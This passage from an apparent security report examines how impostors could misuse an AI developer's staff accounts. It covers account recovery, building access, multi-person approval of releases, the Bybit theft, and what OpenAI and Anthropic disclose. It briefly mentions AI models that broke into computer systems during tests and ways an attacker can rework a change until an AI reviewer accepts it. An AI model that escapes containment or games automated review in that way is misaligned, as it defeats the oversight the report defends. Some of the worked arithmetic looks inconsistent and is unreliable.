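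An attacker might instead persuade Marsh to add the key herself. Some systems register a new device by showing a code on one screen for the user to enter on another, and a caller claiming to be from the IT department could ask her to enter or read out such a code. The guidelines forbid sending the code by email and limit it to one use within ten minutes, which gives the caller less time but doesn't make the call less convincing.

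A company can prevent most of this by accepting only keys it has issued. Many hardware keys can produce a signed statement of their make and model, so the login system can reject unfamiliar types, and the IT department can keep a list of the individual keys it has handed out. The company then has to stock, record and deliver the keys, and an engineer whose key breaks on a trip can't just buy a replacement.

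A delay would also help. If a new key couldn't approve a release for its first 24 hours, Marsh would have a day to see the notification and object, but she would lose a day of release work whenever she replaced a key.

### Recovering a lost account

A hardware key does not protect an account if the help desk will replace the key for anyone who sounds like its owner. Impostors reportedly exploited a similar weakness at MGM and Marks and Spencer.

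Temoshok and colleagues recognise four ways to recover an account: a code the user saved earlier, a code sent to an address on record, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. For most accounts that allow login at the strictest level, two codes obtained in different ways are enough. A thief who has a printed code from an employee's desk drawer and controls her phone number could therefore recover an account that normally requires a hardware key. People who originally proved their identity in person under supervision face a stricter rule and must pass a biometric comparison with the sample taken that day.

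The guidelines also let an organisation add its own method, such as a conversation with an agent, if it has analysed the risks and documented the decision. A help desk call could qualify, but the organisation would have to decide for itself what the agent should ask and when to refuse.

The cheapest improvement is to give each employee two keys. Someone who loses one can use the other to register a replacement, without any recovery. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being lost in a year, and the company replaces a lost key within a week. With one key each, 500 employees would need about 25 recoveries a year. With two each, they would lose about 50 keys a year, but an employee would need recovery only after losing the second key during the same week:

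50 × 0.05 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.05 recoveries a year

or about one every twenty years. The real number would be higher, because people lose both keys at once when a thief takes their bag. They should therefore keep the spare somewhere else, ideally locked up, since it is also one more thing to steal.

When recovery is that rare, a company can reasonably make it slow. It could require Marsh to come to the office with her badge and official identification, and to collect the new key from someone who compares her with the photograph taken when she joined. This excludes an impostor calling from another country. The visit takes an office worker perhaps an hour, but a remote employee might need a flight and be unable to work for two days.

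If a manager vouches for an employee who is recovering her account, the manager should check with her first and then confirm the request with their own hardware key, so that a caller who has cloned the manager's voice can't confirm it. The manager has to be available, and becomes a target too. Under the guidelines, a trusted contact who receives a recovery code by text has a little over 24 hours to pass it on, which gives a busy manager time to check and confirm the request. The company should choose the trusted contact for privileged accounts, because an employee might pick a relative whom an impostor could easily deceive.

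RAND's fifth security level is the strictest and allows no recovery of keys that protect the weights. This leaves an impostor no recovery procedure to exploit, but if an employee loses a key, the company permanently loses whatever only that key could open. Few commercial companies would accept that risk for a model that millions of people use.

### The same problem at the door

A passkey can prove that someone has an employee's key, but not that the person is that employee. When a user deliberately helps an attacker, Temoshok and colleagues write, "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective". The accomplices who kept laptops for North Korean workers are one example. A company can at least check both the person and the credential at an office door.

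The badge should work like a passkey. Some badges transmit a fixed number that an attacker can record and copy onto another card, much like a stolen password. Better badges answer a new challenge each time, using a secret that never leaves the card. A badge that can't be copied still opens the door for whoever is carrying it, so companies add other controls that each stop a different kind of impostor.

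| Control | Who it stops | Who can still get in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge plus PIN | Someone who finds or steals a badge | Someone who has seen the PIN, or whom the owner has told | Forgotten PINs |
| Badge plus fingerprint or face | Most people with a borrowed or stolen badge | Someone with a good enough copy | Rejected staff |
| One-person gate | Someone who follows an employee in | Someone with working credentials | Queues |
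| Guard | Someone in a poor mask or who keeps failing the check | A lookalike, or a stranger with a good story | Wages |
| Escort | A false contractor who wants to look around | A visitor whose escort is careless | Staff time |
| Log and cameras | Nobody at the time | Anyone, until someone checks the records | Time to review them, and privacy |

A fingerprint reader does little good at an ordinary door, because an impostor can follow an employee who holds it open. A gate that admits one person at a time solves this, but if each person takes six seconds, 500 employees need 50 minutes to pass through a single gate. The building will also need a wider entrance for wheelchairs and deliveries, and an impostor will use it if nobody is watching.

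Adding more checks helps only if they test different things. Suppose one impostor in ten can get past each of two checks. If the checks are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if the same stolen credential passes both, one in ten still gets through.

RAND's requirements for buildings become stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. Level 2 calls for guards, cameras and alarms at offices, identity readers at the entrance to secure areas, and a record of visitors. At level 3, anyone walking from a public area to the data centre's machines must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints, and guards must frequently search the premises for intruders, for example every hour. RAND also wants the developer or a high-end security firm to run these controls rather than the building's owner, whose guards may care more about keeping tenants happy than about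 security.

Most of the stricter rules protect the machines that hold the weights. They would do much less to stop an impostor at Marsh's desk, who could change a model without entering a data centre. Her desk depends on simpler precautions, such as a screen that locks after about a minute and a key she takes with her. Yubico's offer to OpenAI's account holders includes a small key designed to stay in a laptop's port. Leaving it there is convenient, but anyone who steals the laptop also gets the key and needs only the PIN or fingerprint to use it.

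At level 4, guards and electronic systems must together prevent any one or two people from reaching the protected machines without further approval. An impostor with Marsh's badge, her PIN and a good copy of her finger would still need someone else's approval.

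## Requiring more than one person to approve a change

Under multi-person approval, an action takes effect only after two or more authorised people approve it. Hardware keys, careful account recovery and guarded doors are meant to stop an impostor from acting as Helen Marsh. Multi-person approval limits what an impostor can do if those measures fail, because someone who has Marsh's account, laptop and key still can't release a model alone. When Google (2019) published the scheme it uses for its own software, it counted an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials as an insider risk, alongside a dishonest employee.

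### From author to running software

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains the scheme. Borg is the system that runs software across Google's data centres. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented the scheme as Google's practice in November 2025. If Marsh worked under it, her change would go through four steps:

1. Marsh, the author, submits the change to a central code store.
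2. At least one other engineer reviews and approves it. The owners of the system it affects must also agree.
3. An isolated build system turns the code into a program. It signs a record that lists the sources, the build settings and the hash of the result.
4. Borg checks the program against a policy for that service before starting it. If the policy requires reviewed code and this code didn't come from the reviewed store, Borg won't run it.

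The fourth step applies even to someone with permission to deploy software. Without this step, review is only a custom that an impostor can skip, as somebody did at xAI. The signed record links the running program to the code the reviewer saw. Google also keeps the readable source code for at least 18 months, so investigators can find out what someone ran.

Settings go through the same review as code. At an AI developer, this would cover the system prompt, provided the company stores the prompt as a setting and not in a separate tool with its own permissions. Changes to the policy are also reviewed, since they count as code changes. Otherwise an impostor could relax the policy and then deploy a harmful version.

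The scheme has gaps. Services that don't handle sensitive data may have looser policies, and Google often has less control over changes that outside developers make to software it imports. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative development of machine learning code, but it doesn't describe the "alternative controls" it uses instead. This exception is understandable, because a researcher may start dozens of experiments in a day, but it covers much of the work that produces a model. If a developer reviewed only the release and not the experiments, the reviewer would be approving a checkpoint made by unreviewed code.

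### Who counts as the second person

Google's scheme supplied key ideas for an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA. At the highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requirements, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the version of the code that a company builds its releases from.

Under the specification, a change's author can count as one of the two people who must agree to it. That is reasonable if the worry is a dishonest engineer, but an impostor logged in as Marsh already counts as one of them and needs to deceive only one more person. A company that worries about stolen accounts should require two approvers besides the author, which is stricter than the specification.

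Some of SLSA's other rules close loopholes an impostor could use. Approval applies only to the final version, so nobody can get a harmless edit approved and then add a harmful one. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, so code that a colleague accepted for an experiment needs a new review before release. The system must also show reviewers clearly what accepting a change will do.

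A reviewer can easily understand a change to a system prompt by reading the lines that changed, but nobody can understand a change to billions of weights that way. For a new checkpoint, the reviewer can check which training run produced it, what code and data went into it, how it performed in tests, and whether its hash matches. These checks rely mostly on signed records, so attackers have a reason to target the systems that produce those records.

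AI coding agents don't count toward the two people required, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. If an agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that installs routine updates, but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. An agent that follows instructions from Marsh's account seems a poor candidate for this exemption, since whoever controls her account also directs the agent.

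### RAND's approvals and delays

At RAND's third security level, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether through a "force submit" feature, direct edits to the files, or a flaw in the approval software.

Stricter rules apply to copying the full weights. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copying operation and agree in advance how many copies it will produce. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Security staff must also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND accepts may cause a significant delay.

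The fourth level deliberately delays changes to the code through which people and programs reach the weights. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing such a change and approving it. RAND intends this wait to counter an attacker who controls several employees' devices and could otherwise propose and approve a harmful change overnight. The delay gives other people a chance to see the change and block it.

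How good that chance is depends on who hears about the change. Suppose ten people receive a notice, and each independently has a 10% chance of reading it and objecting in time. The chance that at least one objects is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The wait achieves very little if nobody is notified. Marsh is the most useful person to notify, because she knows she didn't write the change. Her notice should go through a separate channel, like the one for a new login key.

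The delay slows work most when changes depend on one another. A team that needs five changes, each building on the last, would need at least five days for work that might otherwise take one. RAND applies the delay only to the code that controls access to weights, which shouldn't need frequent changes. A developer that wanted to prevent tampering would have to extend it to system prompts and releases, where a day's wait is harder to accept.

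At the fourth level, no individual or pair can physically reach the protected machines without further approval. Ordinary two-person rules are weaker because an impostor can bring an accomplice, or persuade one real employee to come along, and the two can then vouch for each other. At the fifth level, even authorised people can't work with the system unless other trusted staff are present. A company that follows these rules needs enough people on duty at night to replace a failed machine.

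The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed much more about the fourth and fifth. They disagreed most about measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. A mandatory one-day wait would presumably be one of these measures if it covered most of a company's code.

### How much another approver helps

Nobody has published a rate at which impostors deceive code reviewers, so the figures in this part are invented. Suppose an impostor logged in as Marsh needs approval from two colleagues and has a 10% chance of deceiving each. If the two chances are independent, the impostor deceives both 1% of the time, just as with two independent checks at a door. They probably aren't fully independent. The colleagues may read the same misleading test report, or each may assume that the other has checked properly. Suppose there is a 3% chance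 of some shared failure that deceives both. The total becomes

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, four times as high. Adding a third approver would bring it down only to about 3.1%, because the shared failure would deceive the third person as well. After the second approver, a company would gain more by removing shared failures than by adding people.

It also matters who chooses the approver. Suppose any one of 20 reviewers can approve Marsh's change, and each has only a 5% chance of being deceived. An impostor who can approach all of them succeeds with at least one with probability

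1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

This assumes that no reviewer warns anyone. Now suppose the impostor asks them one at a time, and each reviewer who refuses has a 30% chance of reporting the attempt, which ends the attack. The chance that an attempt fails without a report is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the impostor's overall chance is

0.05 × (1 + 0.665 + 0.665^2 + … + 0.665^19) ≈ 0.15

Reporting therefore cuts the risk from 64% to about 15%, although most refusals still go unreported. The same assumptions give these results for other rules:

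| Approval rule | Impostor's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any one of 20 reviewers, no reports | 64% |
| Any two of 20 reviewers, no reports | 26% |
| Any one of 20 reviewers, 30% of refusals reported | 15% |
| One reviewer chosen by the system | 5% |
| Two reviewers chosen by the system | 0.25% |

Letting the system choose the reviewer is better than letting the author choose, even when only one reviewer is needed, provided the author can't keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until the system picks someone gullible. The drawback is that the chosen reviewer may be asleep or on holiday. They may also not know the code, which would make them easier to deceive, so the system should choose among people who do.

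Encouraging reports takes almost no effort, but reviewers who dislike a change are used to leaving a comment for its author, who in this case is the impostor. A reviewer with doubts about a change to release settings should call Marsh on a number from the company's records, as a help desk worker should.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, hackers stole about 400,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The stolen ether was worth some $1.4 billion to $1.5 billion and was held in a cold wallet, which is kept offline. According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three people had to approve any transaction from the wallet.

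Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from one company wallet to another. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. All the signers saw the correct address on their screens, Zhou said in a statement quoted in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. But the request they signed gave the attackers control of the first wallet.

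The hackers had altered the web page where the signers read and approved transactions. The page belonged to Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators traced the attack to a Safe developer's computer, and that the altered code specifically targeted Bybit's signers. Bybit had an interest in blaming its supplier, but Safe's own report came to the same conclusion, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking operation.

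The right Bybit staff gave the required approvals on their own devices, and no published finding indicates that an impostor signed for any of them. If three signers had each had an independent 10% chance of being deceived, the attackers would have had a one in a thousand chance of deceiving all three. But the signers all relied on the same altered page, so deceiving three was hardly more difficult than deceiving one, and a fourth would probably have approved the transaction too.

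Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device that held their keys. Careful checking there might have exposed the fraud, though such devices don't always display a transaction in a form people can understand.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers do a second check by calculating the hash with different software on a separate, secure computer and comparing it, byte by byte, with the one on their hardware device. For a model release, an approver could fetch the proposed files on a second machine, read the changes there, and sign the hash of those files. The pipeline would then release only files with exactly that hash, so nobody would need to compare long strings by eye. This might add five or ten minutes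 to each approval, which is reasonable for a release but not for every small edit. The two approvers should preferably use different checking tools, so that an attacker couldn't deceive both by altering one tool.

The Bybit case is more useful for understanding how approvers can be deceived than for estimating how much harm a similar attack on an AI developer would cause. Bybit couldn't simply cancel the transfer, whereas an AI developer can withdraw a bad model once it notices the problem. Withdrawing the model, however, doesn't fix insecure code that customers have already copied into their own products.

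### Approval without reading

An attacker doesn't need to deceive a reviewer who approves changes without reading them. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an older version of the specification's list of threats, excludes this "rubber stamping" from its scope, along with collusion and harmful code that looks harmless. A system that records two approvals can't confirm that the reviewers understood the change.

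AI coding tools are making careful review harder to sustain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

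| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a good change may need no comment. But nearly a third of pull requests had no human review at all, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically. Such a company doesn't have multi-person approval for those changes, even if it requires it for the rest.

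The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This offers little reassurance about impostors, because nobody has a reason to reverse a harmful change that is well hidden. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. But AI developers are also keen on AI and may well face the same pressure.

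Approval without reading quickly undoes the benefit of a second approver. Suppose each approver is deceived 10% of the time when they read a change, but reads only half of them. The chance that one approver lets a harmful change through is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

and the chance that two do so independently is 0.55^2, or about 30%, instead of 1%.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as the number of changes, and track the code that people no longer look at. An AI developer could reserve careful review for system prompts, release settings, training data filters and the approval rules themselves. If two people spend half an hour each on ten such changes a week, the reviews take ten hours of staff time. Giving 1,000 changes a week the same attention would take 1,000 hours, the full-time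 work of about 25 people. Even without a rule requiring this much review, AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

A developer can also test its reviewers by slipping in flawed changes that it has made sure can't reach customers. This would measure how many they catch. It would also make bad changes less rare, which may keep reviewers from becoming too lenient, since people checking whether two faces match become more lenient when mismatches are rare. Testing takes up reviewers' time, and they may resent it.

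Automated review is a useful addition to a second human reviewer but a poor substitute for one. A program checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first. But if every change goes through the same AI reviewer, any type of problem it misses can get through in every change, and an attacker with access to the same product can privately rewrite a harmful change until the reviewer accepts it.

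### One attacker with two accounts

Approval software counts accounts, so one person with two accounts can pass as two people. SLSA gives the example of an attacker who proposes a change from a secondary account and approves it from a primary one. The remedy is to keep track of everyone who has permission to review. An early version of SLSA also had the organisation match each account to a real, trusted person, so that two accounts with the same owner counted as one reviewer. Somebody has to keep the list of reviewers up to date as people join, leave and change jobs, and a new engineer may have to wait a day or two before approving anything.

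Matching accounts to people doesn't stop an impostor who has stolen accounts from two employees. The records would show that Marsh proposed the change and her colleague approved it. Such an attack is plausible, since Hacktron's researchers obtained the sessions of more than one OpenAI employee through a single flaw, although nobody accepted the change they proposed. If each approval requires a touch of the approver's hardware key, two stolen sessions aren't enough. The 24-hour delay is a further safeguard, because either of the real employees might notice a proposal or approval they didn't make.

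An administrator who can create accounts or switch off the approval rule doesn't need a second account. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* suggests two-person approval and activity logs for the administrators of build systems, and two-party review for any change to the recorded rules a system checks software against. SLSA's source requirements also treat a lapse in a control as a break in its history, so a company can't switch off review for an hour and then claim that review was continuous. These rules make it harder for one administrator to fix a fault alone at night, so companies want an emergency exception.

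### Emergency overrides

When a service fails, Google lets developers run code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a justification, and the system saves a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate check looks for software started this way at least once a day. RAND, by contrast, wants no bypass for security-relevant code at its third level.

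An impostor with Marsh's account could invent an emergency as easily as a real engineer could report one. The written justification wouldn't stop them, so stopping them would depend on how quickly the security team reacted to the notice. If the team took half an hour to ring Marsh, a harmful system prompt would be in use for half an hour. That might be tolerable, because the company can change the prompt back. An override that let someone copy the weights would be much worse, because the company couldn't retrieve a copy made before the team reacted.

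The two positions are easier to reconcile if the override allows fewer kinds of change. Restoring the previous version, which two people have already approved, can end most emergencies caused by a bad release. A company could let one person restore a recent approved version immediately and require two people for anything new, even in an emergency. An impostor might still restore a version with a known flaw, so the company would have to remove flawed versions from those that one person can restore.

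## What AI developers disclose and what the law requires

To judge whether an AI developer follows such rules, outsiders have to rely mostly on what the developer publishes. A developer can promise to do something (a commitment) or say that it already does it (a claimed practice). An independently checked fact, which someone outside the company has tested and reported, is stronger evidence than either. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published about how they identify their staff is claimed practice.

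### OpenAI's staff and offices

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new AI laws, devotes two pages to security. OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and access controls such as multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logging. "Unreleased" presumably covers any weights OpenAI hasn't made public, including those of the models its customers use.

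OpenAI doesn't say how many people must approve, who chooses them, or what second factor it requires. A one-time code would count as a second factor, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Cloudflare. OpenAI uses hardware keys internally, according to the FIDO Alliance, but it's unclear whether every employee must have one.

OpenAI also claims access controls and inspections for the buildings that host its models. Its framework doesn't mention office doors or biometrics. Public information about its doors comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) summarises the report as describing fingerprint scans for access to sensitive labs. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarises it as describing scans for "certain office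 areas", so the scanners probably don't cover every door. It is unclear what kind of scanner OpenAI uses, whether staff also need a badge, or what happens when the scanner rejects someone.

The same report described a practice called "tenting", in which employees could discuss a restricted project only with colleagues who had clearance for it. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing", though OpenAI later loosened the arrangement. Tenting is a form of the compartmentalisation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. Members of a small team are also likely to know each other's faces, but an impostor who passed for one of them would gain access to a great deal at once.

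OpenAI also reportedly kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and blocked its other systems from making outside connections without approval. These measures evidently didn't cover everything, because Hacktron's researchers reached a private code store from outside a year later.

SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident. The press report about the scanners is more than a year old, and OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied it in its recent documents.

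In its 2024 post about research infrastructure, OpenAI said that employees could search AccessManager for a resource, and GPT-4 would suggest a role that could reach it. People still had to approve the role. The tool was meant to steer staff towards narrow permissions, which limit what an impostor gets from any one account. However, it would also help an impostor who had taken over an employee's account, but didn't know the company's systems, to find out which role to request.

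OpenAI's newer statements are mostly about containing its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that since the Hugging Face incident it has cut its frontier training computers off from the internet, and that it has its strongest models continuously try to break out. This should make stolen weights harder to send abroad, but it does less against someone with a working employee account, who can use whatever route employees use. Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

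### A passkey rule for outside users

OpenAI has published a much more exact rule for people who don't work there. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers and organisations AI capabilities that ordinary accounts don't have. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains. They can use any compatible security key. Members who don't comply can use only the standard models in ChatGPT.

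Members also have to prove their identity before they join. The company Persona checks a government identity document, and OpenAI considers other signals, such as the state of the applicant's device. The identity check connects a real person to the account, and the passkey protects that account at each login. If an impostor passed the identity check with a stolen identity, the passkey would protect the impostor's account.

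This rule isn't evidence of how OpenAI's staff log in. OpenAI had to publish it because members need to know which key to buy, but it can give employees instructions privately. The staff rule may well be stricter than the public one, and it may have exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

Anthropic has described its staff controls in more detail. In May 2025, it activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for its model Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new controls and describes the main ones.

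The most relevant safeguard is two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Anthropic says this makes it less likely that a single compromised account would expose the weights. It doesn't say whether the employee can choose the second person.

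Anthropic also says it uses hardware keys for multi-factor authentication, enforced session timeouts, layered office security and procedures for managing guests. It lists phishing among the attacks it considered, along with break-ins at its offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment. The physical measures it lists don't include fingerprint or face readers, but the list is only a summary. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans to sweep its premises for intruders and stage break-ins to test their security. Neither measure appears in the 2025 summary, though Anthropic may do both and prefer not to say so.

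Anthropic says it requires signatures for code, requires extra reviews for some changes, and makes a named team responsible for each critical part. It also uses Claude to help re-check minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. If no person checks these updates, an impostor could use one to add harmful code that only Claude would review. Anthropic says it uses Claude this way especially for less sensitive files, which limits the risk if the company has correctly judged which files are sensitive.

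Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had gaps, listing "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as future work. It didn't say how many there were or whether any affected access to model weights.

### Which impostors ASL-3 covers

ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. It excludes sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic widened the exclusion in the month it activated the standard, having previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

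Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it, while a "basic insider" has no such access. If Marsh's job let her request access to those systems, she would count as sophisticated even if she knew nothing about hacking.

If a criminal gang took over Marsh's account, an attacker within scope would have the permissions of someone out of scope. Anthropic's definitions don't settle how the company would treat this case. The account would still have some protection, because the two-party rule applies whoever is using it. But if Anthropic tests its defences only against the attackers it lists, it should make sure the list includes a criminal with a privileged employee's credentials. If a foreign intelligence service impersonated Marsh, both the attacker and the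 employee whose permissions it used would be out of scope.

### What changed at Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document ASL-3 comes from. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version left almost no meaningful commitments about which models the company may release. But Anthropic (2026) did keep a minimum for security, promising in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its protections "will be at least as rigorous as those we have in place today". It adds that the methods may change and that it can't guarantee how well they will work against future attackers.

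This commitment is difficult to check. If Anthropic replaced its two-party rule with an automated review, it could argue that the new control was just as rigorous, and outsiders would have no agreed way to test that claim.

The roadmap's security goals go beyond ASL-3's focus on theft to include preventing "sabotage and/or manipulation" of models. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, including by employees. This could expose an impostor who uses Marsh's account in ways she never does. By July 2027 the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of an unpublished list of security improvements.

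Anthropic can change these goals. In May it postponed the first phase of its more experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September to put the people and money into general hardening. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### The published claims compared

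| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff login | Multi-factor authentication and hardware keys (claimed) | Hardware keys and session timeouts (claimed) |
| Entry to buildings | Access controls where models are hosted (claimed); fingerprint scans in some areas (press report) | Layered office security and guest management (claimed) |
| Multi-person approval | For weights (claimed) | For weights, at the time of each request (claimed) |
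| Future changes | Yearly review of the framework (commitment) | Protections at least as rigorous as in February 2026 (commitment) |
| Outside checks | Security audits and certification; findings unpublished | Security audits and certification; findings unpublished |

Google's account of how it approves software is also claimed practice, while the stricter review that xAI promised in 2025 is a commitment.

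Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes what its help desk does when someone reports a lost key. This is the largest omission concerning impersonation, because attackers apparently got into MGM and Marks and Spencer by posing as staff to help desks. Neither developer clearly states that two people must approve a change to a system prompt.

### What outsiders have checked

When AI developers advertise outside testing, they often mean tests of their models, which can't show whether a stranger could get into their offices. For example, in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes how more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o before its launch.

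The companies' security certificates are more relevant. Both companies cite ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Outside auditors carry out the assessments, so the certificates are stronger evidence than the companies' own statements. But an auditor can confirm that the help desk has a written procedure and keeps records without testing it by calling and impersonating a member of staff. The published certificates don't include the number of such test calls or how many succeeded.

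Anthropic says outside auditors examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and made "important suggestions", which it doesn't list. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. The trust didn't use that power for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the trust should do so next time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced plans for an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That review concerns models that broke into computer systems during tests, so it may not cover staff identity.

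The clearest independently established facts are about failures, such as Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. At Anthropic, a few contractors from data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a secret string that programs use instead of a login. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

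The contractors may not, strictly, have impersonated anyone, but the case shows that a key alone is weak evidence of who is using it. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic says that nobody took weights or customer data.

It would be unfair to conclude from this that the companies' other controls don't work, because failed attempts rarely become public.

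### What the law asks of developers

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI says the Californian law requires it to publish the technical and organisational procedures it uses to manage catastrophic risks, publish a transparency report on each model the law covers, and report critical safety incidents. Under the European code, it publishes a summary of how it assesses serious risks and ensures adequate cybersecurity for its models. OpenAI commits to reassessing the framework at least once a year, publishing important changes within 30 days, and writing a plan to correct this if it finds that it isn't following the code.

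The framework is therefore a useful guide to what one large developer thinks these rules require. OpenAI names multi-party approval only as an example of how it controls access to weights, and doesn't mention impersonation, biometrics or account recovery. OpenAI evidently believes it can comply without telling the public how it would recognise an impostor. A regulator might disagree, or might ask for those details in private.

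These duties are also aimed at very large harms. The framework's definition of a systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An impostor who made a chatbot offensive for a few hours would fall far short of that, but one who made a popular coding model write insecure software might cause that much harm. Adding up the damage could take months.

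Incident reporting has a similar limit. OpenAI says it investigates an incident before deciding whether the law requires a report, so an impostor whom nobody notices won't be reported. It is also unclear from the framework whether a break-in like Hacktron's, in which an outsider reads some code and harms nobody, would have to be reported.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to adopt stronger rules requiring AI developers to secure the systems they control and support independent assessments. The paper lists weak access controls among problems that have persisted for decades. Requiring OpenAI to let outsiders test its security claims could add a lot, since a general duty to be secure wouldn't add much to what it already claims.

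### Secrecy and verification

Anthropic says it removes details from the public version of its roadmap to protect valuable ideas and to avoid telling attackers too much about its defences. The second reason justifies withholding some details. If a company published the questions its help desk asks, an impostor could prepare the answers. If it named the two people who approve releases, an attacker would know whose accounts to steal.

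It is a weaker reason for withholding the rules themselves. An attacker who learns that two people must approve a release still has to deceive or impersonate both, and would probably discover the rule on the first attempt. Publishing the rule also makes it harder for the company to drop it quietly.

Secrecy offers limited protection against impostors in particular. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its board, its trust and all full-time employees, so someone who passed for an employee might read it. Letting staff see it makes sense, because they are more likely to notice a broken rule if they know the rule exists. But the company shouldn't count on the redacted parts staying secret from a determined attacker.

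An auditor could confirm a good deal without publishing anything that would help one:

| Claim | What the auditor examines in private | What the auditor could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use hardware keys | The login settings of every account | The share of privileged accounts that can log in without one |
| Two people approve access to weights | The full approval log | The number of exceptions |
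| The help desk resists impostors | Recordings of test calls | The number of calls and successes |
| Strangers can't enter | Reports of staged attempts | The number of attempts, and how many reached a restricted area |

The auditor should examine complete records where possible. Suppose a log contains 1,000 grants of access, five of which had only one approver. An auditor who checks 60 at random finds at least one of the five with a probability of about

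1 − 0.94^5 ≈ 0.27

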